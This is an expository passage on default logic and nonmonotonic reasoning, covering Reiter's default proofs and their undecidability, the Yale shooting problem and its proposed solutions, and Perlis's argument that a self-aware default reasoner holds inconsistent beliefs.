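Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* illustrates how much one default step can depend on. An airline travel program assumes that a person's home town is Palo Alto unless it has information to the contrary. It has no entry for John Doe's home town, but it does have a general rule that people live in the city where their employer is. It may also hold the name of John Doe's employer and that employer's city, stored in quite different places. If it holds both, the default doesn't apply. The program therefore has to try to deduce a home town and fail before it can use the default, which takes more than checking for an entry.

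Reiter notes that "fail to deduce" is a notion about the deductive system as a whole, not a notion of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". A default step depends partly on there being no derivation of the negation of its justification, and no line in the proof can show that. Derivations that use the conclusions of other defaults must also be ruled out, since the justification has to be consistent with all of the extension E.

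For defaults whose justification and conclusion are the same, which Reiter calls normal, the check is simpler. His 1979 report announces a complete proof theory for a very large class of common defaults, and shows how to connect it to a theorem prover. The lecture slides *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2005) give a compact definition of such a proof. A default proof of a sentence is a finite list of normal defaults in which

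1. the facts and the conclusions of the listed defaults together entail the sentence,
2. the facts and those conclusions are consistent together, and
3. each default's prerequisite follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults listed before it.

If the facts are consistent, a sentence has a default proof exactly when it belongs to some extension. An ordinary derivation can establish two of the conditions for a default proof. The other condition is that no contradiction is derivable, so it may not be possible to check a default proof by going through its lines.

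### One default is enough

No program can always check the consistency condition, even for theories with no facts and a single normal default of the form ": A / A".

If E doesn't contain not-A, the default applies, and the stages produce A and its consequences. This agrees with the guess only if A doesn't entail not-A, which is the case when A is satisfiable, meaning that some interpretation makes it true.

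If E does contain not-A, the default can't apply, and the stages produce only logical truths. These include not-A only if A is unsatisfiable.

So the theory always has exactly one extension, and

A belongs to the extension exactly when A is satisfiable.

With only one extension, it makes no difference whether the reasoner is credulous or sceptical.

A question is semi-decidable if some program eventually outputs yes whenever the answer is yes, though it may run forever when the answer is no. Whether a first-order sentence is a logical truth is semi-decidable, because every first-order logical truth has a proof and a program can go through all possible proofs in turn. For any sentence B, either B is a logical truth or not-B is satisfiable. If satisfiability were also semi-decidable, we could always find out whether B is a logical truth by running the first program on B alongside a satisfiability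 program on not-B until one of them output yes. But Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide logical truth for every first-order sentence. So satisfiability is not semi-decidable, and neither is the question of what follows from a default theory.

The sentence "every event has an earlier one, no event is earlier than itself, and whatever is earlier than an earlier event is earlier" is satisfiable, but only with infinitely many events. A program that searches for a contradiction or for a finite interpretation that satisfies the sentence will therefore never find either. A person can show that the sentence is satisfiable by thinking of the negative whole numbers, and a programmer could build that trick in. But the theorem implies that, whatever tricks the program uses, it will either fail to recognize some satisfiable sentence or accept an unsatisfiable one.

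The same result means that any proof system that never certifies a false claim about what follows by default must be incomplete, leaving some true claims without a proof. In any proof system, a program must be able to check whether a given text is a proof. If every default conclusion had a proof, a program could find it by checking all texts in order of length. Whether a claim follows by default would then be semi-decidable, which the result rules out.

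Many individual conclusions still have a finite proof. To show that the Tweety rule applies, we only have to describe a world with one flying bird and no penguins, in which all the facts are true. We can also write a program that draws a default conclusion only after finding such a description, and prove that it never applies a default wrongly. But that program will miss some of the conclusions that Reiter's definition prescribes. No program outputs exactly those conclusions for every first-order theory, so we cannot prove that any program does.

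A program can believe A from the start and withdraw it only if it finds a refutation. If A is unsatisfiable, not-A has a finite proof, so the program can find that proof and retract A. But if A is satisfiable, the program may never be able to stop searching. Its belief about A settles in the limit, though the program may never be able to establish that this has happened.

### Gödel's second theorem

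Unlike the undecidability result, an argument from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies even to easy cases, at least when the reasoner has to justify its defaults from its own premises. Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and which has enough arithmetic to state and prove basic facts about its own proofs. Ordinary number theory is an example. Let X be any sentence.

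1. Suppose we can prove in T that not-X is unprovable in T.
2. We can also prove in T that if T is inconsistent, then not-X is provable in T, because everything follows from a contradiction.
3. From these two, we can prove in T that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent theory of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency. So the supposition in the first step is false.

The choice of X makes no difference. If X is "0 = 0", T cannot prove that "0 ≠ 0" is unprovable in T, even though nobody expects to derive "0 ≠ 0" from number theory. If we add the facts about Tweety to T, the enlarged theory cannot prove that "Tweety doesn't fly" is unprovable in it. So if a reasoner takes the unless-clause to mean "not-X cannot be proved from my premises", and must prove this before using a default, it will never use one. Reiter's requirement is even harder to meet, because a justification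 must be consistent with the reasoner's default conclusions as well as its premises.

Reiter's definition is still coherent, because an extension requires only that the justifications be consistent with it, not that anyone prove they are. Someone outside the system can sometimes prove this. If she accepts T and also assumes that T is consistent, she can immediately prove that "0 ≠ 0" is unprovable in T. The reasoner could adopt her assumption as a new axiom, but the reasoner's unless-clause would then refer to T plus that axiom, and the same argument would apply to this larger theory.

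The reasoner could also adopt the weakest reading of the clause, that it has so far found no reason against X. It can confirm this by checking its own records, but it may then have to retract its conclusions after further reasoning.

Gödel's theorem also applies only to theories that contain a good deal of arithmetic. A flight timetable or a list of birds contains none, and a program may be able to check the consistency of either completely. But avoiding arithmetic isn't enough, because the single default ": A / A" shows that the problem remains in first-order reasoning even when there are no facts.

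### Normal defaults

Theories with only normal defaults always have an extension. The proof builds one in stages. At each stage, we add as many conclusions as we can, without contradiction, from defaults whose prerequisites we have already reached. A normal default can't defeat itself in the way that ": A / not-A" does, because its justification is the same as its conclusion. Two different extensions of a normal theory always contradict each other, as in Nixon's case. If the facts are consistent, so is every extension.

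This guarantees that the reasoner has something to conform to, but it doesn't make conformity provable, since ": A / A" is itself a normal default.

If all the defaults are normal, a credulous conclusion survives the addition of any number of other normal defaults, because its default proof uses only the defaults on its own list and so remains a default proof. A sceptical reasoner can still lose conclusions. If we start with only the Quaker rule, it concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, but it loses that conclusion when we add the Republican rule.

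A sceptical reasoner can lose a conclusion even when the only fact added is one it had already inferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with two normal defaults, which violates Cautious Monotony. In a concrete version, the first default lets the reasoner presume that Ann is at home. The second lets it presume that Ann is out if Ann or Bob is at home. With no facts, only the first default can apply initially. The reasoner concludes that Ann is at home, and therefore that Ann or Bob is at home, and the second default then fails its consistency test. If we add "Ann or Bob is at home" as a fact, the second default can apply first, which produces another extension in which Ann is out and Bob is at home. The reasoner then no longer concludes that Ann is at home.

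Normal defaults can also fail to match what their designer meant. In an example from the lecture slides, students are normally adults, adults are normally employed, and students are normally not employed. Tom is a student. The theory has two extensions, and Tom has a job in one of them, although the rule about students is more specific and presumably should take precedence. The designer can change the rule about adults to "Adult(Tom) : Employed(Tom) and not Student(Tom) / Employed(Tom)", which leaves only the extension she wanted. But the new rule is only semi-normal, because its justification contains more than its conclusion, so an extension is no longer guaranteed to exist. The rules about Ann, Bea and Cal coming to dinner were also semi-normal. According to the slides, such repairs become clumsy as the number of rules grows, and explicit priorities among the defaults would be neater.

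In 1988 Witold Łukaszewicz restored the guarantee that every theory has an extension by changing the definition of an extension. His reasoner keeps a record of the justifications it has relied on and refuses any later default whose conclusion conflicts with them. In the dinner example, the reasoner can presume that Ann comes on the assumption that Bea doesn't, and it then refuses to add Bea. But it has no reason to think that Cal is coming, so whoever wrote the rule "Bea comes unless Cal comes" may well think the reasoner has broken it.

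### Propositional theories

The other restriction is to propositional theories, which do without "every" and "some". Each sentence in such a theory is built from finitely many atomic sentences with words such as "and", "or" and "not", so a program can test consistency by trying every combination of truth values. If there are also finitely many defaults, the program can try every set of defaults that might have been applied, work out the resulting beliefs, and check whether they form an extension. It always stops, and we can prove that its answers exactly match the definition.

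Trying every set of defaults can be slow. With 20 defaults there are 1,048,576 sets, and if there are also 20 atomic sentences, a single consistency test may have to go through 1,048,576 combinations of truth values. Cleverer methods avoid much of this work in practice, but they are expected to have limits in the worst case. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether a propositional default theory has an extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ (reported in Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic*, 2008). Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply, whereas testing satisfiability means deciding only whether some choice works. Most complexity theorists expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to stay hard even for a program that could test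 satisfiability instantly.

Stillman (1992), in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, found that deciding whether an extension exists is just as hard when all the defaults are semi-normal. If they are all normal, an extension always exists, but deciding whether a sentence belongs to some extension is still complete for Σ₂ᵖ. Deciding whether it belongs to all of them is complete for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ.

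Some of the difficulty comes from the number of extensions. Ten pairs of defaults of the form ": a / a" and ": not-a / not-a", each pair with a different atomic sentence, produce 1,024 extensions. The slides' proof that sceptical reasoning is hard adds one more default, ": not-F / not-F", where F is a formula that contains these ten sentences and some others. An extension lacks not-F only if its choices for the ten make F true whatever the truth values of the others. So a program that decides whether the sceptical reasoner concludes not-F has to search through the choices and, for each of them, through the truth values of the others. Restricting the facts to a simple form for which consistency tests are fast doesn't remove the difficulty, because there may still be too many extensions.

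A program that can compute extensions can also test persistence directly. If a theory has three atomic sentences, only 256 sentences differ in meaning, so we can add each one to the facts and check which conclusions still hold. With five atomic sentences, the number exceeds four billion. Restricting the logic to propositional sentences doesn't restore Cautious Monotony, since the example about Ann and Bob was already propositional.

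Computation doesn't help with accuracy, because W and D don't record how often Quakers are pacifists. Some later variants of default logic give each default a maximum error rate, but someone has to check whether that maximum is correct.

Even with a perfect decision procedure, the conclusions might not be the intended ones. Andersen and Rendsvig describe a wedding to which only you and your aunt Petunia are invited. If she goes, you have a reason to go, because you enjoy her company. If she doesn't, you also have a reason to go, because otherwise the couple will have no guests. You don't know whether she will go, so you believe neither prerequisite, and in Reiter's logic neither default applies. The only extension contains nothing but logical truths. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's rule for "or" would let you conclude that you have a reason to go.

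Andersen and Rendsvig want that conclusion too, and they propose that a default "from A, infer B" should normally support the belief "if A, then B" even when nobody knows whether A is true. They admit that this can lead to false beliefs. Someone who accepts the default that struck matches light would believe, before striking any, that if she strikes a match it will light. It follows classically that if she strikes a wet match it will light, which is false. They answer that people sometimes strike wet matches in the reasonable hope of a fire, and change their defaults when it doesn't work. Reiter's reasoner avoids the false belief, but until someone strikes a match it has no belief about whether striking one would light it, so it has little basis for planning a fire.

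## The Yale shooting problem: correct inference, unintended conclusion

To plan how to light a fire, a reasoner has to predict what will be true after someone strikes the match. Mostly it has to predict that things will stay as they are, for example that the logs will still be in the grate and the chimney will still be clear. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that classical logic needs a surprising number of axioms to reach these conclusions, and they called this the frame problem.

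Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, use a notation called the situation calculus, in which facts are true or false in a situation and each event leads from one situation to another. They illustrate the frame problem with John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. From the axiom that people who wake up are then awake, we can deduce that John is awake before breakfast. We can't deduce that he is awake afterwards, because no axiom rules out breakfast sending him to sleep. We could add a "frame axiom" that breakfast leaves people awake, but we would need another for each fact that breakfast doesn't affect, and more for every other event. With 100 facts and 50 kinds of event, there are 5,000 combinations, and most of them need a frame axiom.

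It would be much shorter to write a single default: facts stay true unless something changes them. McCarthy expressed it with his abnormality predicate, applied to a fact f, an event e and a situation s together:

if f is true in s, and f is not abnormal with respect to e in s, then f is true after e happens in s.

Circumscription then minimizes abnormalities, as it did for birds. A model is minimal if no other model has a proper subset of its abnormalities. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

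### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, tested default reasoning on a story with four axioms. They published a revised version of their paper as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

1. At the start, a certain person is alive.
2. Whenever someone loads the gun, it is loaded afterwards.
3. Whenever someone shoots the person with a loaded gun, he is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
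4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event stays true through it.

In the story, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots. No axiom makes any fact abnormal with respect to waiting, so the intended conclusion is that nothing changes during the wait.

We can go through the events in order, assuming at each step that everything is normal unless the axioms imply otherwise. Loading the gun doesn't kill anyone, so the person is still alive and the gun is loaded. Both facts remain true through the wait. The shot then kills him by axiom 3, so we have to accept one abnormality.

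We can also start at the end and assume that nothing is abnormal about the shot, so the person survives it. By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded after the first event, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. This model also has one abnormality.

| | Expected model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
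| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| The only abnormality | his life ends with the shot | the gun unloads during the wait |

(In the expected model the gun is still loaded at the end because the authors wrote no axiom about firing using up the bullet.)

Every model has at least one of these two abnormalities. If the gun is loaded when it is fired, the shot is abnormal, and if it isn't, the wait was. Neither model's abnormality can be removed, so both models are minimal. Counting the abnormalities in the story doesn't favour either model, since each has one. The reasoner can conclude only that the person is alive until the shot and either dead or alive afterwards.

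The second model comes from using axiom 3 backwards. If we knew that the person had survived, it would be sensible to infer that the gun was unloaded. But the reasoner has only assumed that he survived, because survival is normal, and the classical axiom lets it keep that assumption by giving up the assumption that the gun stays loaded during the wait.

Hanks and McDermott show that the same thing happens in Reiter's default logic, where the theory has two extensions. Two different defaults conflict in Nixon's case, whereas in the shooting story a single default, "assume that nothing is abnormal", conflicts with itself when we apply it to different events.

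The reasoner follows its rules throughout, and McCarthy's theorem about minimal models still holds. But the result does not match the intent, since nobody who wrote those axioms meant to leave open whether the gun unloads itself. Hanks and McDermott thought such failures had gone unnoticed because logicians studied the technical properties of default systems, while people with practical problems used default rules intuitively and hoped the logic would support them.

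Shanahan and Hayes (1998) disagreed about how much this matters. Hayes had never been impressed by the example because it didn't seem like a problem to him. Shanahan replied that one should distinguish the story from the difficulty that certain approaches have with it. In ETAI's *Discussion about Ontologies for actions and change* (1998), an online debate among researchers, Hector Geffner explained the difficulty using a principle from control theory, that actions cannot affect the past. If the story stopped after the wait, there would be a minimal model with no abnormalities, and the reasoner would conclude that the gun is loaded. Once we add the shot, the reasoner no longer concludes that the gun was loaded just before it.

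### Later is better, except for cars

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. To compare two models, we go through the story from the beginning and reject whichever first has an abnormality the other lacks. The model in which the gun unloads has its abnormality during the wait, before the shot, so we reject it and conclude that the victim dies.

This preference depends on the order of events, and Hanks and McDermott found no way to express it in the existing versions of circumscription or default logic. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that it could express the preference, but this did little to reassure them. Circumscription was originally attractive because one simple principle was meant to minimise abnormality in the right way for any subject. If someone must first work out which conclusions are right for stories about time,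 and then design an axiom to produce them, the axiom explains nothing. Hanks and McDermott called such axioms "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

Henry Kautz soon found a story in which preferring late changes gives the wrong answer. You park your car at eight in the morning and find at six in the evening that it has been stolen. If we divide the day into ten one-hour waits, Shoham's rule puts the theft in the last one, between five and six. The sensible conclusion is only that the theft happened at some time during the day. If a thief is equally likely to come in any hour, Shoham's rule is right one time in ten. Ordinary circumscription gives the sensible conclusion, because the story has ten minimal models, one for each hour in which the theft could have happened.

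In 1987, Lifschitz and Brian Haugh each proposed minimising causes instead of changes. In their approach, a fact changes only if some event causes it to, and the reasoner assumes there are no causes beyond those the axioms require. Loading causes the gun to be loaded, and shooting with a loaded gun causes death. Waiting causes nothing, so the gun stays loaded. But this made indirect effects harder to handle. Suppose the victim was walking when he was shot, and we add an axiom that dead people don't walk. If the axioms list death as the only effect of the shot, nothing causes him to stop walking, which contradicts the new axiom. We have to list the end of his walk as another effect. The stolen car is also a problem, because if waiting causes nothing, the car must still be there, and discovering that it has gone contradicts the theory.

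Baker and Ginsberg (1989) offered yet another solution in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, though they admitted that it was hard to imagine what one more could contribute. They based it on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

### Listing every cause

In 1991, Reiter, the inventor of default logic, gave a solution that uses no default logic at all. For each fact, the modeller writes one "successor-state axiom" that states exactly when the fact is true after an action. For the shooting story, two are enough:

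the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading, or the gun was already loaded;

the person is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before it, and it was not a shot from a loaded gun.

We also need the premise that loading, waiting and shooting are different actions. The rest is classical deduction. After loading, the gun is loaded by the first axiom and the person is alive by the second. After waiting, the gun is still loaded because it was loaded before. After the shot, the person is not alive. The first axiom rules out any model in which the gun unloads during the wait. A theory with 100 facts needs 100 of these axioms, however many actions there are, though an axiom gets longer if many actions affect its fact.

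The words "if and only if" achieve what minimisation was meant to achieve, by having the modeller claim that she has listed every cause of change. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, worked through about a dozen test problems using closely related axioms, which state the only possible explanations of each change. Once the modeller claims that her list is complete, the proof that the victim dies is as permanent as any other classical proof. If there is also a fixed limit on how many facts can be true at once, a program can decide whether the theory guarantees a wide range of properties over time, such as that nobody ever fires a loaded gun at a person, although this takes exponential time in the worst case.

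But the claim is often false. Suppose we learn that a friend removed the bullets during the wait. If we treat this as one more action in the theory, the first axiom entails that the gun is still loaded. If we add the premise that it isn't, the theory contradicts itself. To get a sensible answer, the modeller has to replace the axiom with one that mentions removing bullets. So the modeller still has to withdraw conclusions, but now does it from outside the logic, much as in Morgan's account.

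Hayes made a similar suggestion earlier, in ETAI's 1997 online debate, *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*. He argued that someone who hears about a car assumes it works. If she then hears that the tank is empty, she may drop that assumption as part of understanding the sentence, and a monotonic logic might be enough for the reasoning that follows.

Reiter called his solution a simple one that works "sometimes". It deals most easily with actions whose effects are definite and direct.

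### A test for theories of action

Lin and Shoham (1991), in *Provably Correct Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, complained that the field had no criterion for judging its many solutions, and that researchers disagreed about the problems as well as the solutions. They proposed a criterion called epistemological completeness.

We first fix a list of facts that interest us. A state is a complete description of a situation, which gives each fact on the list as true or false. A theory T is epistemologically complete about an action if it is consistent and, for every state D before the action and every fact F on the list,

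T together with D entails that F is true after the action, or

T together with D entails that F is false after the action.

Anyone who knows everything relevant beforehand should be able to predict everything relevant afterwards. Circumscription of the four Yale axioms fails this test because it doesn't settle whether the gun is loaded after the wait, even given that the person is alive and the gun is loaded before the wait.

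*Concurrent Actions in the Situation Calculus* (Lin and Shoham, 1992) explains the frame problem in the same terms. The axiom that painting Block 10 turns it blue is complete as long as the colour of Block 10 is the only fact on the list. If we add "Block 9 is red" to the list, the axiom becomes incomplete, and we need a frame axiom that painting Block 10 does not change the colour of Block 9. The frame problem is how to achieve completeness without writing out all these frame axioms.

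In *Provably correct theories of action*, Lin and Shoham (1995) first write a long monotonic theory, with all its frame axioms, and prove that it is complete. They then write a short theory that uses circumscription and prove that it has the same consequences in the original vocabulary. They do this for a wide class of theories with deterministic actions, meaning actions that have only one possible outcome in each state. This is an advance on judging a default theory by whether its answers look right, because the long theory is an exact specification that the short one can be proved to match.

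Completeness requires only that a theory make definite predictions, which may be wrong. A theory in which waiting always unloads guns is as complete as one in which it never does. The proof assumes that the modeller has chosen the right facts and stated the effects of each action correctly.

Lin and Shoham's treatment of the stolen car shows how easily something can be missed. In their version, the car is there at first and gone after two waits. In each wait, one of three things happens: someone steals the car, the owner returns, or both happen at once and the theft fails. Nobody can steal the car once the owner is back. They show that their theory is complete and that it yields the answer they consider right: the owner had not returned by the end of the first wait, and the theft happened in one of the two waits.

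Their axioms entail more than this. If the owner had not returned by the end of the first wait, that wait can't have been a return, or a return and a theft at once, so the theory entails that someone stole the car then. Nothing in the story supports this conclusion. It follows only because their list of possible events has no entry for a wait in which nothing happens. If we add one, the theft can be in either wait. The completeness proof could not have revealed the omission, because the theory predicts the result of every action on its list.

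Lin and Shoham ran into a problem similar to the Yale problem. They wanted an axiom by which the owner's return cancels a simultaneous theft, unless something else cancels the return. Minimising cancellations gives two minimal models. In one, the return cancels the theft. In the other, something cancels the return for no reason and the theft goes ahead. Lin and Shoham suggested writing instead that a return cancels a theft unless a murder happens at the same time. They thought this would be good enough for many applications, but it means listing exceptions again, which brings back the qualification problem.

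### Intended models

Sandewall (1994), in *Features and Fluents, Volume I*, tried to define what a modeller intends before choosing any logic. He describes a game between an "ego", which performs actions, and a world, which responds to them. The game's rules determine which histories are possible for a scenario description, and these histories are its intended models. A default logic also picks out a set of models, by preferring some to others. The logic's range of applicability is the set of descriptions for which it picks exactly the intended models.

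Sandewall worked out the range of about a dozen methods, some of them new. He also looked for upper bounds, which are roughly the limits beyond which a method picks the wrong models. In many cases the upper bound matched the range he had already proved, so the result could not be improved.

Shoham's preference for late changes allows such a proof in a simple class of scenarios. In these scenarios, we know every fact at the start, each action has definite effects that the axioms state in full, facts can change independently of each other, and we make no later observations. In the intended history, nothing changes except as the axioms require. Any other history that satisfies the axioms must first differ from the intended one after some action. The two histories are the same until then, so both contain the changes that the axioms require at that action. The other history must therefore contain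 an extra change, which is an extra abnormality, so Shoham's rule rejects it and only the intended history is left.

The shooting story belongs to this class once we know whether the gun was loaded at the start. The stolen car story doesn't, because it includes a later observation. A version of the shooting in which, instead of waiting, someone spins the cylinder of a revolver holding a single bullet doesn't belong either, because we intend to leave open whether the gun will fire. Shoham's rule prefers the history in which the spin changes nothing, which implies that the victim dies. Occlusion, one of Sandewall's remedies, keeps both outcomes by exempting from minimisation any fact that an action might affect.

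Before Sandewall, researchers mostly kept a logic until someone found a story it got wrong, then looked for another. A theorem about a whole class of scenarios is far better, since it covers stories nobody has thought of. But to rely on it, we need to know that our story belongs to the class, which for the shooting means knowing that nobody else touches the gun. The rules that determine the intended models must also be right. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. If the rules have facts persist forever, a logic can match the intended models perfectly and still wrongly conclude that the gun is loaded after all those years.

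Hayes objected in the ETAI debate that Sandewall's method starts in the wrong place, because people have intuitions about tables, liquids and lies but not about technical notions such as inertia. We therefore can't use intuition to check the underlying game. Until someone tells us what good common-sense reasoning is, Hayes argued, proofs about these formalisms are "just an exercise in pure mathematics". Sandewall left the comparison with common sense to psychologists. He replied that designing a robot requires a model of the robot and its surroundings, and that control engineers use ideas such as "state" in these models without consulting anyone's intuitions.

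Both are right about the task they have in mind. In the same debate, David Poole distinguished a language for describing a domain one already understands from a store of facts that a program must interpret as best it can. Someone using such a language can read the manual and check that her scenario meets its conditions, but with a store of facts, there may be nobody who can do that check. Shanahan suggested judging formalisms by whether robots that use them do what they are supposed to. Hayes answered that a robot's success also depends on its sensors and the rest of its design, so a good result may not be due to the logic.

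### McDermott's change of mind

McDermott was a founder of non-monotonic logic, but the shooting problem helped turn him against the larger project behind that logic. McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, traces the project to a 1978 manifesto in which Hayes called for an all-out effort to write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic, without the distraction of computer programs. McDermott concluded that progress had been slight because the project assumed that a great deal of thinking is deductive, or nearly so, which he had come to believe was false. Default logic was supposed to cover the part that isn't quite deductive, but in the shooting story it had failed at one of the tasks people had most expected it to perform.

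Hayes came to blame the frame problem on the situation calculus, which he had helped to invent. In 1997 he argued that this notation suits a world in which only one robot acts and nothing else happens, and that describing a growing plant in it requires an action called "grow". As further evidence, he said that people working on language or industrial planning hardly noticed the frame problem. Sandewall answered that newer formalisms with explicit times could already describe events that no agent causes.

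Geffner replied more directly to pessimism like McDermott's. He thought researchers had spent years asking which device to add to logic to make it non-monotonic, and had found several that worked. The harder question was what the rules meant, and by 1997 he believed researchers had largely answered that too, at least for the basic cases. In their answer, a rule about what is true now and what will be true next constrains how a system can move from one state to another. On this reading, the rules of the shooting story describe a small machine in which nothing unloads the gun during a wait. Geffner acknowledged that these solutions have limits, such as restrictions on the form of a rule's conclusion.

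This is a good answer to the charge that default reasoning about action can't be made to give the intended results, but a weaker one to McDermott's doubts about common sense in general, because it requires someone to describe the machine first. An engineer can do that for a warehouse robot, because she decides what the robot can do and who else may enter. The owner of a parked car has no comparable list of everything that might happen to it during the day.

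## Perlis's argument: a default reasoner that knows it makes mistakes

The owner of a parked car assumes that it is still where she left it, but she also knows that a few such assumptions of hers are false. In *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* (1986), Donald Perlis argued that a default reasoner with this much self-knowledge has inconsistent beliefs. If he is right, nobody can prove such a reasoner consistent, even with a faster computer or better axioms.

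### Oracles, jumps and fixes

Perlis divides default reasoning about Tweety into three operations. In the first, the reasoner establishes that it doesn't know that Tweety can't fly. Perlis calls the source of this information an oracle, because no program can always supply it. The reasoner may then conclude that Tweety tentatively flies. The second operation is the jump, in which the reasoner drops the word "tentatively" and treats "Tweety flies" as true. The third is the fix, which it needs if it later learns that Tweety is an ostrich. It has to notice that its old and new conclusions clash, suppress the old one and record that Tweety is atypical.

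Circumscription, default logic and McDermott and Doyle's non-monotonic logic have no step for correcting an earlier conclusion. When we add the premise that Tweety is an ostrich, we work out what follows from the new premises and ignore the old conclusion that Tweety can fly. Perlis imagines a reasoner of this kind that cannot explain why it said Tweety could fly. He thinks a reasoner with common sense should remember its default conclusions and expect that some of the ones it still holds are wrong.

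Perlis says that a reasoner believes a sentence if it is willing to use it as a step in working out what to do. A driver who ignores the possibility that her car has gone believes that it is where she parked it, even if she admits she isn't certain. If she looked up the bus times in case it had gone, she would believe only that it is probably there. Perlis uses this definition to answer the objection that default conclusions are only guesses, so conflicts between them do no harm. Conflicts between beliefs matter because nobody can carry out a plan that relies on Nixon both being and not being a pacifist.

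### Israel's argument and Perlis's repair

Perlis built on David Israel's *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?* (1980), which accused non-monotonic logicians of confusing logic with the forming of beliefs. Israel held that there is no logic of deciding what to believe. Loui recounts that he advised researchers to learn from philosophers of science instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that default consequence has uses besides forming beliefs, such as planning and interpreting stories. In *The Zoo Keeper's Paradox*, Chan (1992) replies that default logics were meant only to extend beliefs by rules such as "birds typically fly", not to settle beliefs in general.

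Israel had another argument, which survives both replies. He said that any rational agent believes that some of its beliefs are false, so its beliefs can't all be true together.

Perlis found a gap in the argument that a reasoner contradicts itself if it believes that some of its beliefs are false. Suppose a reasoner has just three beliefs: that the baker's is open, that Tweety flies, and that at least one of its beliefs is false. To reach a contradiction, it would have to conclude that one of these three is false, which requires the premise that it has no other beliefs. That premise would itself be a fourth belief. Without it, the false belief could be one that isn't among the three, so the three are consistent.

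The gap closes if the reasoner doubts a list that it can write out in full. Perlis argues that its default conclusions form such a list. He assumes that the reasoner can carry out any classical deduction, and that it is also

- recollective: it has a complete list of its past default conclusions and knows which of them it still believes;
- Socratic: it believes that at least one of the default conclusions it still believes is false, and it accepts that if the sentence "Tweety flies" is false then Tweety doesn't fly, and so on for every other sentence.

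The contradiction then takes four steps.

1. Because it is Socratic, the reasoner believes that some default conclusion it still holds is false.
2. Because it is recollective, it knows that the ones it still holds are B₁, …, Bₖ.
3. It deduces that B₁, …, Bₖ are not all true.
4. It believes each of them, so it also deduces "B₁ and … and Bₖ".

This is an ordinary monotonic proof, so giving the reasoner more information won't remove the contradiction. The reasoner has to give something up.

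### A hundred birds

Suppose that a zookeeper has 100 birds on her books and has concluded by default that each of them flies. She also believes that at least one doesn't. With F₁ for "bird 1 flies", her beliefs are

F₁, F₂, …, F₁₀₀, and "not-F₁ or not-F₂ or … or not-F₁₀₀".

The first 99 beliefs and the last one together imply that bird 100 doesn't fly, which contradicts F₁₀₀. But removing any one of the 101 beliefs makes the rest consistent. Without F₃₇, for example, bird 37 can be the one that doesn't fly.

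The keeper has good reason to believe that at least one bird doesn't fly. If each bird has a 95 per cent chance of flying, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 fly is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This belief is therefore about 99.4 per cent likely to be true, compared with 95 per cent for each of her conclusions about individual birds.

Suppose that five of the birds can't fly. Then 96 of her 101 beliefs are true. A colleague who believes that each bird flies, and admits no mistakes, has 95 true beliefs out of 100. His beliefs are consistent, but they imply that he has made no errors. If we insisted on a proof of consistency, we would have to prefer the colleague, who is slightly less accurate and much less honest about his error rate.

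The keeper's beliefs are inconsistent, so by classical logic she can deduce anything, including that the zoo has no birds. If she uses Reiter's consistency test, she also can't draw any new default conclusions, because nothing is consistent with an inconsistent set.

### Lotteries and prefaces

Perlis recognised his example as a version of two older puzzles. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, exactly one of 100 tickets will win. Each has a 99 per cent chance of losing, so for each ticket it seems reasonable to believe that it will lose, but together these beliefs imply that no ticket wins. In David Makinson's preface paradox, a careful historian believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that it surely contains some mistakes.

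The puzzles differ in why the person thinks that one of the beliefs is false. The lottery's rules guarantee that one ticket wins, so if 99 have lost, the last must have won. The historian is only generalising from the mistakes in other careful books. If a reader checks 99 of her 100 claims and finds them all correct, that is no reason to doubt the last one.

The zookeeper is like the historian in this respect, because her admission rests on what she knows about defaults. If she watches 99 birds fly, the last still has a 95 per cent chance of flying, so she should drop the admission. But the historian has separate evidence for each claim and may know which claims are weakest. The zookeeper, like the ticket holder, has the same reason for each of her conclusions, so she can't tell which to give up first.

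This matters for Pollock's principle of collective defeat, under which a reasoner rejects every conclusion in a set whose members defeat one another. The principle is sensible for the lottery, since few people are sure enough of losing to throw their ticket away. If the keeper followed it, she would have to give up all 100 conclusions because a few are wrong. A reasoner that did the same with all its defaults would be consistent but have no default conclusions left.

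### Weaker admissions

Perlis also tested the three formalisms with less self-knowledge, and found that each runs into trouble before it is both recollective and Socratic.

In non-monotonic logic, a default is itself a sentence that the reasoner believes, such as "every bird that can consistently be supposed to fly does fly." To admit that this default is fallible, the reasoner must also believe that some bird can consistently be supposed to fly but doesn't. These two sentences contradict each other, so the reasoner is inconsistent even if it remembers none of its past conclusions.

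Circumscription stays consistent but loses its default conclusions. Given that Tweety is a bird, we can infer that Tweety flies by minimising the number of flightless birds. If we add that some bird doesn't fly, without saying which one, the conclusion no longer follows, because Tweety is that bird in one of the minimal models. We could restore the conclusion by adding the premise that Tweety is not the exception, but that is what we wanted to infer by default.

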